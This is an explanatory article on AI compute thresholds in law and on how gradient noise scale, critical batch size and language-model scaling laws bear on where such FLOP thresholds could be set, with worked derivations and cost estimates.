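# Can training efficiency statistics anchor compute thresholds in AI regulation?

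## What a compute threshold is and what would anchor it

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law or policy places extra duties on an AI model's developer. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on the kind of number that chips use for fractions. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law sets one at 10^26, ten times higher, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

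These numbers count total operations, not operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has covered. FLOP per second, the figure on a chip's data sheet, would be the car's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand of them at full speed would need about a year to reach the European threshold.

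Both thresholds are round powers of ten. Whether they could have a firmer basis depends on how regular training is, which machine-learning researchers have statistics to describe. Two of these statistics, the gradient noise scale and the critical batch size, concern how much data a model can usefully process at once. Connecting them to a number in a statute takes several steps, and explaining the connection requires some technical terms.

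### What happens in training

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. In a sample of English, a token averaged 3.94 characters.

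At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 (ln 8) and a perplexity of 8.

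The software then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. An optimizer, a rule for updating parameters, uses the gradient to shift each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One round of shifts is an optimizer step. The gradient from a single passage is a poor guide to the right direction, so developers average the gradient over a batch of many passages before each step. Meta's largest model was trained with batches of up to 16 million tokens. At that size, its 15.6 trillion training tokens would take about a million steps.

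Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training is any training that comes afterwards, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the software rewards the better ones. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They therefore recommended counting only pretraining compute. The European law counts more than pretraining, and there is still no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

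### Counting the operations

For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter works on every token, a short rule gives the pretraining total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about 2, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about 4 more, because at each layer the software has to calculate both how the loss depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second calculation lets it continue back to the previous layer.

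Meta published both inputs for its largest Llama 3 model. Six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens is 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 3.8 × 10^25. The model's total is almost four times the European threshold and 38% of the Californian one. The rule also fits older models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23. This agreement is weak evidence that the rule is accurate, since developers probably calculated many of the published totals with the same formula.

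Two DeepMind models in the same table used nearly the same total training compute despite a fourfold difference in size. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, for a total of 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, for a total of 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP.

Two corrections to the rule matter in practice. The rule omits the operations that compare each token with earlier ones in the context. These add only about 4% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama at its normal training context of 8,192 tokens, but their share grows with longer contexts. The larger correction is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters for such models. It lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion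 parameters, 13 billion of them active, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

### Chips, hours and money

Converting operations into chip-hours requires knowing how fast chips actually run in training. Meta got about 400 trillion operations per second from each of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or 41% of the rated peak. At that speed, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or about 18 days on a cluster of Meta's size. The Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, or just under six months on the same cluster.

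An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the compute-trading platform Ornn on September 7, 2026, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did the same calculation in early 2024. His *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* assumed $2 an hour and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100 as the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used.

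| Assumptions | Operations per second per chip | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, early 2024, 8-bit | 800 trillion | $2.00 | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| September 2026 price, 8-bit | 800 trillion | $3.28 | $11 million | $114 million |
| September 2026 price, 16-bit | 400 trillion | $3.28 | $23 million | $228 million |

These sums cover chip rental for one training run without failures. Clark multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, and doing the same here would raise the bottom row to about $34 million and $342 million. Salaries, data and earlier experiments are additional costs.

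The dollar figures are uncertain because GPU rental prices vary with the contract and over time. Clark's $2 assumed a bulk discount; the market average in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, was $5.78 for the first quarter of 2024 and $2.80 for March 2026. That average barely moved over the winter of 2025–26, yet SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which launched an index of one-year contracts, reported that H100 rents rose 40%. Ornn's price rose by more than a fifth in the month to September 7, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply by the end of November. These price changes would have moved a threshold set in dollars but did not affect one set in operations. A threshold in operations also doesn't depend on whether the developer uses 8-bit or 16-bit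 arithmetic.

### What a threshold does

Crossing a compute threshold triggers duties such as notifying a regulator, testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but it does not establish that the model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, describe compute as a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They want the threshold to serve as an initial filter, followed by closer evaluation to decide which safeguards a model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some harmful ones, so the fair objection to a particular threshold is that it sorts models badly, for instance because most of those worth examining now fall below it.

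### Four tests for an anchor

To anchor a threshold is to give a reason for it to sit where it does, and to stay there, beyond the fact that somebody picked a round number. Training compute can supply such a reason to the extent that the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Can a developer predict the compute before training?
2. Does compute predict capability?
3. Does the relation between them last?
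4. Can an outsider check the figure?

Developers choose the number of parameters and training tokens, so they can closely estimate a run's total compute in advance. Meta's team started from a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and extrapolated to find the best way to divide the large budget. They arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what they then built. It is harder to predict how much compute a run will need to reach a given level of performance. A regulator who only wants advance notice can rely on the first kind of estimate, but deciding where to set the threshold requires the second.

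Whether compute predicts capability depends on how well compute predicts loss and how well loss predicts capability. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas linking loss to compute, model size or data, tend to be smooth, but the relationship between loss and what a model can do is less regular. Meta's team forecast their largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from runs at least 3,800 times smaller, with some help from the older Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly too low. GPT-3's arithmetic, however, improved abruptly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions scored close to zero, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute of the 13-billion-parameter version. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article replies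 that all-or-nothing performance is often what matters, since the answer to a sum is either right or wrong. The Meta forecast is impressive, but it covers one benchmark and one developer's training recipe (the combination of architecture, data, optimizer and settings), whereas a statute has to cover every developer's.

Training recipes also change, which is a problem for a permanent threshold. For example, between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta replaced the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the average English token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. The same number of tokens, and so the same number of FLOP, then covered about a quarter more text, a gain that a count of operations doesn't capture. As such gains accumulate, models below a fixed threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler point out reasons to raise it too: regulators may learn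 that models just above the threshold pose little risk, and cheaper compute brings smaller developers into scope.

An outsider who knows the number of parameters and tokens can check a model's training compute with the multiplication above. Without them, the outsider can get a reasonable but imprecise estimate by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and their operating speed. Heim and Koessler argue that compute providers could confirm usage without disclosing a developer's secrets. Operating speed varied little across the stages of Meta's pretraining, from 38% to 43% of the chips' peak, but an outsider who did not know whether a run used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic could be wrong by a factor of two. An error that large hardly matters for a model at a tenth of the threshold, but it can determine which side of the threshold a closer model falls on.

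### From gradient noise to a legal line

Batch size does not appear in the rule for training compute. A developer who doubles the batch and keeps the number of tokens fixed spends the same compute in half as many steps. So it isn't obvious that a statistic about batches has anything to do with a legal limit on operations. The connection runs through the number of tokens a model needs, and the whole argument looks like this:

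1. The gradient noise scale, a ratio that compares how much gradients vary between examples with the size of the average gradient, estimates the critical batch size.
2. Beyond the critical batch size, larger batches save little time and waste data. The batch size therefore affects how many tokens a run needs to reach a given loss.
3. Tokens and parameters together fix the compute.
4. For a given training recipe, compute predicts loss.
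5. Loss predicts capability.
6. Capability tracks risk well enough to justify extra duties above a fixed number of operations.

The third claim is close to bookkeeping. The claims about noise and batches are empirical, and researchers can test them on small models at modest cost. The claims about loss and capability are also empirical, but they hold only within a given training recipe or range of model sizes, so algorithmic progress and new kinds of post-training can make them less reliable. The last claim is partly a policy judgement that gradient measurements cannot settle.

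Every threshold in force counts operations, which a developer can do without measuring gradient noise. The noise scale could have a narrower use. Two runs with equal parameters and equal FLOP can end at different losses if one used batches far above the critical size, because part of its compute shortened the run instead of improving the model. If the noise scale reliably shows how large that part is, equal compute can stand for roughly equal training, at least within a recipe. If it does not, compute and loss are only loosely related, even before accounting for better algorithms.

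## The 2018 experiments on gradient noise and batch size

For most of the 2010s, developers found workable batch sizes by trial and error. By 2018, image-recognition teams were training on batches of up to 64,000 images, and OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 used batches of more than a million moments of play. Nobody could explain why some tasks tolerated much larger batches than others. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) proposed that the gradient noise scale would predict how large a batch a task could tolerate. They wrote the paper with the OpenAI team behind the Dota agents, and all three later co-founded Anthropic.

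A developer can split a batch among many chips, each of which computes the gradient for its own share. The largest useful batch therefore limits how many chips a developer can use to shorten a run.

### Deriving the noise scale

Let θ be the list of the model's parameters, and L(θ) the loss averaged over all the data that training could draw on. G is the gradient of L at θ, with one entry per parameter. Computing G exactly would mean processing all the data before every step, so the software uses an estimate, g, which is the gradient averaged over a batch of B examples.

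If the examples are independent draws from the same data, g equals G on average. The spread of g around G is given by its covariance matrix, Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the gradient's components, and the other entries describe how the components vary together. Doubling the batch size therefore halves the variance of g.

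Now suppose the optimizer takes a step of size ε against the batch gradient, from θ to θ − εg. This is plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss from the slope and curvature at the starting point:

L(θ − εg) ≈ L(θ) − ε Gᵀg + ½ ε² gᵀHg

Gᵀg is the sum of the products of matching entries in G and g. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the slope changes as the parameters change. The term with ε is the decrease in loss from moving down the slope. The term with ε² is the increase in loss from overshooting as the loss curves upward.

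Because g is random, the next step is to average over all the batches the software might have drawn. Gᵀg averages to |G|², the squared length of the true gradient. The curvature term averages to more than GᵀHG, because it squares the errors in g and they no longer cancel:

average new loss ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ ε² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(HΣ) is the total variance of the gradient weighted by curvature. Noise leaves the expected downhill gain alone and only adds to the overshoot. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best step size:

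best ε = |G|² / [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

With this step, the expected drop in loss is ½|G|⁴ divided by the same bracket. A perfect gradient would remove the noise term and give the largest possible drop, ½|G|⁴/(GᵀHG). Comparing the two:

expected drop = largest possible drop / (1 + N/B), where N = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

The gradient noise scale, N, is measured in examples, as is the batch size, B. When B equals N, one step makes half the progress it would make with a perfect gradient. When B is a hundredth of N, a step makes about 1% of that progress, and doubling the batch nearly doubles it. When B is a hundred times N, a step makes about 99%.

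The trouble with this formula is H. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel from the top and bottom, leaving

simplified noise scale = tr(Σ)/|G|²

The simplified noise scale is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. It can be higher or lower than the full formula's result, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has two parameters, a true gradient of (3, 4) and single-example variances of 2,400 and 100. Then |G|² is 25, tr(Σ) is 2,500 and the simplified noise scale is 100. If the parameters don't interact and the loss curves ten times more sharply along the second than the first, the full formula gives about 20. If the loss instead curves ten times more sharply along the first,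 the full formula gives about 227.

McCandlish and colleagues concede that the derivation contains "many unfounded assumptions". It treats the loss as quadratic over each step and the examples as independent, which requires a batch much smaller than the data set. It also assumes SGD with the ideal step size at every step, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) emphasize this difference in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. The derivation covers only the training loss, so it doesn't address how well the model handles new data.

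The most doubtful assumption is that the best single step is also best for the whole run. McCandlish and colleagues found that choosing the ideal size for each step worked well for a few steps and then made little progress. In ordinary training with a fixed learning rate (the setting that controls step size), steps settled at about twice the size that was ideal for a single step. The derivation therefore describes training poorly in detail, and the evidence for the noise scale has to come from experiments.

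### Estimating it from two batch sizes

On a cluster, measuring the simplified noise scale costs almost nothing. Each chip already computes a gradient from its own small batch, and the software then averages these into the gradient for the whole batch. Noise makes a gradient longer on average, and it does so more for small batches:

average |g|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

Two batch sizes give two equations for the two unknowns. Writing b for the batch on one chip and B for the whole batch, the solutions are:

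tr(Σ) ≈ (|g(b)|² − |g(B)|²) / (1/b − 1/B)

|G|² ≈ (B|g(B)|² − b|g(b)|²) / (B − b)

In the two-parameter example, with eight chips processing 50 examples each, the squared length of the gradient would average 75 on a single chip and 31.25 for the combined batch of 400. The formulas use these two averages to recover the total variance of 2,500 and the true gradient's squared length of 25, which give a noise scale of 100. Real measurements vary from step to step, so McCandlish and colleagues kept a running average of each quantity and then divided one average by the other, because a ratio of noisy numbers tends to come out too high.

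The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose 16-fold, then fell back once they restored the settings. They attribute this to smaller steps letting the parameters settle closer to a minimum of the loss, where the true gradient is small relative to the noise. Well-tuned runs gave consistent values at equal loss, but a badly tuned run can give almost any value, so an outsider couldn't rely on a reported noise scale without knowing how the developer chose the learning rate.

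### The trade-off between data and steps

The formula for one step leads to a formula for a whole run. Let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples that a run needs to reach a given loss, so that E = B × S. Smin is the number of steps it would need with perfect gradients. If N stays constant, a step with batch size B achieves 1/(1 + N/B) of a perfect step, and therefore

S = Smin (1 + N/B)

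Multiplying by B gives the data:

E = Emin (1 + B/N), where Emin = N × Smin

Emin is the least data that can reach the target, which a run approaches as its batches become very small. Moving the 1s to the left and multiplying the two equations makes N and B cancel:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

N changes during a real run, so McCandlish and colleagues fitted this curve to the results of complete training runs. They defined the critical batch size as Emin/Smin in the fitted curve and predicted that it would roughly equal the noise scale averaged over the run. The table applies the formula to three batch sizes. Compute is proportional to data for a model of fixed size, so the last column shows total training compute for a hypothetical run that needs at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

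| Batch size | Data, relative to minimum | Steps, relative to minimum | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

All three runs end at the same loss, but the last one is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the others are well below it. Batch size alone can therefore decide, in principle, whether a model is in scope, though few developers would choose the last row. It uses 5.5 times as much compute as training at the critical size and saves 45% of the steps. A developer who stays at or below the critical size never uses more than twice the minimum compute. That factor of two is about as large as the error in an outsider's compute estimate from not knowing whether a run used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

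### How well the prediction held up

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained each kind of model at many batch sizes, searching for the best learning rate for each size. They recorded how many steps and examples the fastest runs needed to reach a series of targets. For a classifier trained on SVHN, a data set of house numbers photographed from the street, the targets were error rates on the training images ranging from 20% down to 0.4%. They fitted the trade-off curve to these points to get the critical batch size, which they compared with the simplified noise scale from a single well-tuned run.

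The tasks covered image classification, image reconstruction with two autoencoders (networks that compress images and then reconstruct them), prediction of words in news text, seven Atari games and Dota 2. The curve closely fitted the results for most tasks. The table gives averages over each training run, and its last column shows the predicted batch size divided by the measured one.

| Task | Unit | Measured critical batch size | Simplified noise scale | Predicted ÷ measured |
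|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | images | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| SVHN, house numbers | images | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | images | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, photographs | images | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| SVHN autoencoder | images | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| SVHN variational autoencoder | images | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Billion Word, news text | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
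| Atari, seven games | frames | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 | about 2.5 |
| Dota 2, one against one | frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 |
| Dota 2, five against five | frames | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 | untested |

The agreement across tasks is impressive, since the noise scale varies by a factor of about ten million and every tested prediction is within a factor of ten, except for the autoencoders, where it is 20 times too low. McCandlish and colleagues describe the ratio in the last column as varying by about an order of magnitude, but their averages run from 0.05 to 8, a 160-fold range. The noise scale was too high for image classifiers and Atari and too low for the autoencoders and one-against-one Dota, and they had no explanation for the pattern.

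Errors of this size make a single run much less efficient. A developer who used the SVHN noise scale of 4,000 as the batch size would train at eight times the measured critical size. By the trade-off formula, the run would then use nine times the minimum data, compared with twice the minimum at the critical size. The full noise scale, which includes the Hessian, was closer to the measured critical size for SVHN, but it takes more work to measure.

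The largest entry in the table, 8 million for Dota 2, is the batch size the Dota team was using, which McCandlish and colleagues treated as a lower bound. It doesn't test the theory, because full Dota 2 training took too much compute to repeat at many batch sizes.

### Growth during training

The noise scale changes greatly within a run, which the averages don't show. On the news text, it was about 1,000 tokens early in training and averaged 150,000. For ImageNet it went from 4,000 to an average of 30,000, and for full Dota from 100,000 to 24 million. The measured critical sizes also grew, typically by a factor of ten or more. The formula suggests a reason, which is that |G|² shrinks as the loss nears a minimum, while the variation between examples stays roughly constant. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a blog post about the work, gives a more intuitive explanation. An image classifier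 first learns edges and textures, which a few pictures are enough to show. Later, when it has to tell cats from dogs, many more pictures contain something new.

The noise scale grows during training, which suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them as the run proceeds. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that batch size should be proportional to the square root of the noise scale, and that this should improve efficiency by only about 4% for the house-number classifier. The gain in their trials was somewhat larger but still modest.

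Model size seemed to affect the noise scale only indirectly, through the loss. McCandlish and colleagues compared three sizes of LSTM, an older type of language network, and found similar noise scales at equal loss. Larger networks ended with higher noise scales because they reached lower losses. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, found the same for more modern networks. If this holds generally, a developer can measure the noise scale on a small model and apply it to a large one, at least over the range of losses that the small model reaches.

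The change over time also helps explain a result in reinforcement learning. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's Dota team compared a batch of 123,000 time steps with one of 983,000. They had hoped for a speedup in proportion to batch size, about eightfold. Early in training the speedup was only about 2.5, so the larger batch used 3.2 times as much data to reach the same skill. An average noise scale of 24 million would imply nearly the full eightfold speedup. Under the trade-off formula, a speedup of 2.5 implies a critical size of about 270,000 at that stage, not far from the 100,000 that McCandlish and colleagues had measured at the start of training. The comparison is loose because the Dota team did not retune the learning rate for each batch size. They expected the speedup to improve as the agents got better.

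### Google's experiments on batch size

A month before the OpenAI paper, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google Brain published a much larger set of experiments in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of data set, model and optimizer. For each batch size, they tried many combinations of learning rate and other settings, usually 100, and counted the fewest steps needed to reach a target error on data the model had not trained on. They did not try to predict the critical batch size from gradients. Their experiments tested performance on new data, which the OpenAI derivation leaves out, and they found no evidence that large batches make models worse.

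For every workload, doubling the batch at first halved the number of steps, then reduced it by less, and eventually did not reduce it at all. The trade-off curve from the OpenAI formula has the same shape, except that it only approaches the last stage. Doubling stopped halving the steps at a batch of 16 examples for some workloads and 8,192 for others, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536.

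Where the two groups studied similar cases, their numbers look compatible. Shallue and Dahl (2019), in *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks*, report that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, still benefited from larger batches on ImageNet up to at least 65,536. McCandlish and colleagues put the critical size for the same network and data at 15,000. On their curve, a batch of 65,536 needs 23% more steps than the minimum and more than five times the minimum data, so a larger batch would still save some steps.

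The Google results suggest that the limit depends on the optimizer as well as the task. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps only up to a batch of 16 with plain SGD, but up to 256 with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next. The experiments in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) likewise gave much larger critical batch sizes for Adam and another optimizer, K-FAC, than for SGD. Yet the simplified noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², contains no term for the optimizer. McCandlish and colleagues tried rescaling the gradients as Adam does before measuring them, with mixed results.

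Model size also mattered in some of the Google experiments. Narrow versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, made better use of large batches than wide ones, even with the same target error. A web data set supported slightly smaller batches than a news data set, although it had about 850 times as many sentences.

OpenAI suggested that the noise scale explains a major part of the variation Shallue and colleagues found. That is plausible for differences between tasks, which the noise scale tracked over a huge range, but much less plausible for differences between optimizers. Shallue and colleagues had a more basic objection to such theories, which was that if the critical batch size depends on the model's current parameters, it changes during training, and nobody can estimate it efficiently for a whole problem in advance. They admitted that their own method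 also worked only "retrospectively".

### Why the ratio cannot set a threshold

The OpenAI blog post connected the noise scale to policy from the beginning. It reported that the compute behind the largest models was doubling every 3.5 months, and attributed this growth to both willingness to spend and the ability to spread training over more chips. OpenAI expected spreading training over more chips to allow further growth, because harder tasks and better models had higher noise scales. It called on policymakers to work out how to use such measures to anticipate future AI systems.

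The noise scale is useful evidence about how quickly developers can put compute into a run, but setting a legal threshold requires knowing how much compute a model needs to reach a given capability. The critical batch size doesn't determine that amount because it is only the ratio of the minimum number of examples to the minimum number of steps (Emin/Smin). For example, a task that needs at least a billion examples and 10,000 steps has a critical batch size of 100,000, and so does a task that needs at least a trillion examples and 10 million steps. For the same model, the second task takes a thousand times as much compute.

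The formula does give the factor by which a particular batch size increases compute, 1 + B/N. A regulator who knew a run's batch size and critical size could divide its total FLOP by this factor to compare developers more fairly. For a run at half the critical size, the factor would be 1.5. But the regulator would still need Emin to know what total to expect, and McCandlish and colleagues obtained Emin by repeatedly training models to the target at different batch sizes. There are no such runs for a frontier model that nobody has trained yet.

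The alternative is to extrapolate from smaller models. Kaplan and McCandlish did this just over a year later in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), where they expressed the ideal batch size as roughly a power of the loss.

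## GPT-3 and the first scaling laws for language models

Most of the runs in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* used the same batch size, 524,288 tokens. This was too large for the smallest models and wasted much of their compute, so their raw FLOP counts overstated how much compute they needed. Kaplan, McCandlish and their co-authors used the critical batch size to convert each run's compute into the minimum that could have reached the same loss, then fitted a scaling law to the corrected figures.

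### Correcting compute for batch size

The team trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the critical batch size depended on the loss a model had reached but, at equal loss, not on the model's size:

critical batch size ≈ 200 million tokens / loss^4.76

By this formula, the critical batch size doubles with every 13% drop in loss. The gradient noise scale gave roughly the same values, but the team used direct measurements of the critical batch size for the rest of their analysis.

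For a run that used compute C at batch size B, the 2018 trade-off formula gives the minimum compute:

Cmin = C / (1 + B/Bcrit)

Bcrit is the critical batch size at the loss the run reached. The corrected figures fitted a power law:

loss ≈ (3.1 × 10^8 / Cmin)^0.050

Cmin is in petaflop/s-days here. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 per second. The table applies both formulas to three loss values.

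| Loss | Critical batch size | Minimum compute | Compute at a batch of 524,288 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 270,000 tokens | 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP | 7.1 × 10^16 FLOP |
| 3.0 | 1.1 million tokens | 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 2.5 | 2.5 million tokens | 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

A run that ended at a loss of 4 used almost three times the minimum compute, and one that ended at 2.5 used 1.2 times the minimum. Without the correction, loss therefore seems to fall faster with compute than it does, and the fitted exponent is 0.057 instead of 0.050. This small difference has a larger effect the further the laws are extrapolated. To reach a loss of 1.48, a model needs 10^25 FLOP under the corrected law and 1.4 × 10^24 under the uncorrected one. Correcting for a batch statistic therefore changes the predicted compute by a factor of seven, enough to move a run from the European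 threshold to well below it.

Neither prediction is very reliable at that scale. Because the exponent is so small, predicting compute from loss is much less accurate than predicting loss from compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, so a 1% error in loss becomes an error of about 22% in compute.

The 2020 laws also start to contradict one another before compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate law for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of data. At 10^25 FLOP, their rule for dividing compute gives about 260 billion tokens. The data law puts the lowest possible loss with that many tokens at 1.66, but the compute law predicts 1.48. The researchers noticed the conflict and estimated that it begins at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Even the top of that range is below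 the European threshold, so by their estimate the compute law should fail before reaching it.

### Batch sizes for GPT-3

GPT-3 was the first large test. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured the gradient noise scale during training and used it to guide their choice of batch size, which rose from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model to 3.2 million for the largest. They describe this in one sentence and don't publish the noise measurements, so it is unclear how closely the batch sizes followed the measurements.

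The 2020 formulas give a critical batch size of about 14 million tokens for a run with GPT-3's compute, over four times what OpenAI chose. At that ratio, GPT-3 would have used about 23% more compute than the minimum. The formula could still be right, because the critical size is much smaller early in a run and a developer may reasonably choose a batch size between the early and late values. Kaplan and colleagues had also warned that they were "not especially confident" in the formula far outside the losses they had studied.

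All eight GPT-3 models processed 300 billion tokens, so batch size affected the number of steps but not the FLOP count. The largest model took about 94,000 steps and would have taken 600,000 with batches of 0.5 million tokens.

Brown and colleagues found that loss kept following the power law as compute increased by another two orders of magnitude, with only a slight departure from the trend.

### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

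A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the best number of parameters grows as Cmin^0.73 and the best number of tokens as Cmin^0.27, where Cmin is the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss. By these exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

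Two years later, a DeepMind team reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways. One was to find which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute along the training curves. Another was to fix nine compute budgets, vary the model size within each, and locate the size with the lowest loss. For the last, they fitted a formula to all the final losses. With P for parameters and T for tokens, it is

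loss = floor + a/P^α + b/T^β

The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other terms are the penalties for a limited model and limited training. Since compute is about 6PT, T can be replaced by C/(6P). Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero then gives

αa/P^α = βb/T^β

and the best P grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, so that α equals β, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute.

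The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, with about the same compute. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two large runs. Still, Chinchilla was clearly better for about the same compute, and a threshold in FLOP would not distinguish between the two models.

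### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule. The OpenAI team had lowered the learning rate over the same long period in every run, including runs it evaluated long before that period ended. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They did more than 900 training runs on two data sets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced OpenAI's original result, before its batch-size correction, and then fixed one problem after another. The table gives the exponent for model size at each stage.

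| Stage | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup (original exponent 0.88) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the operations in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

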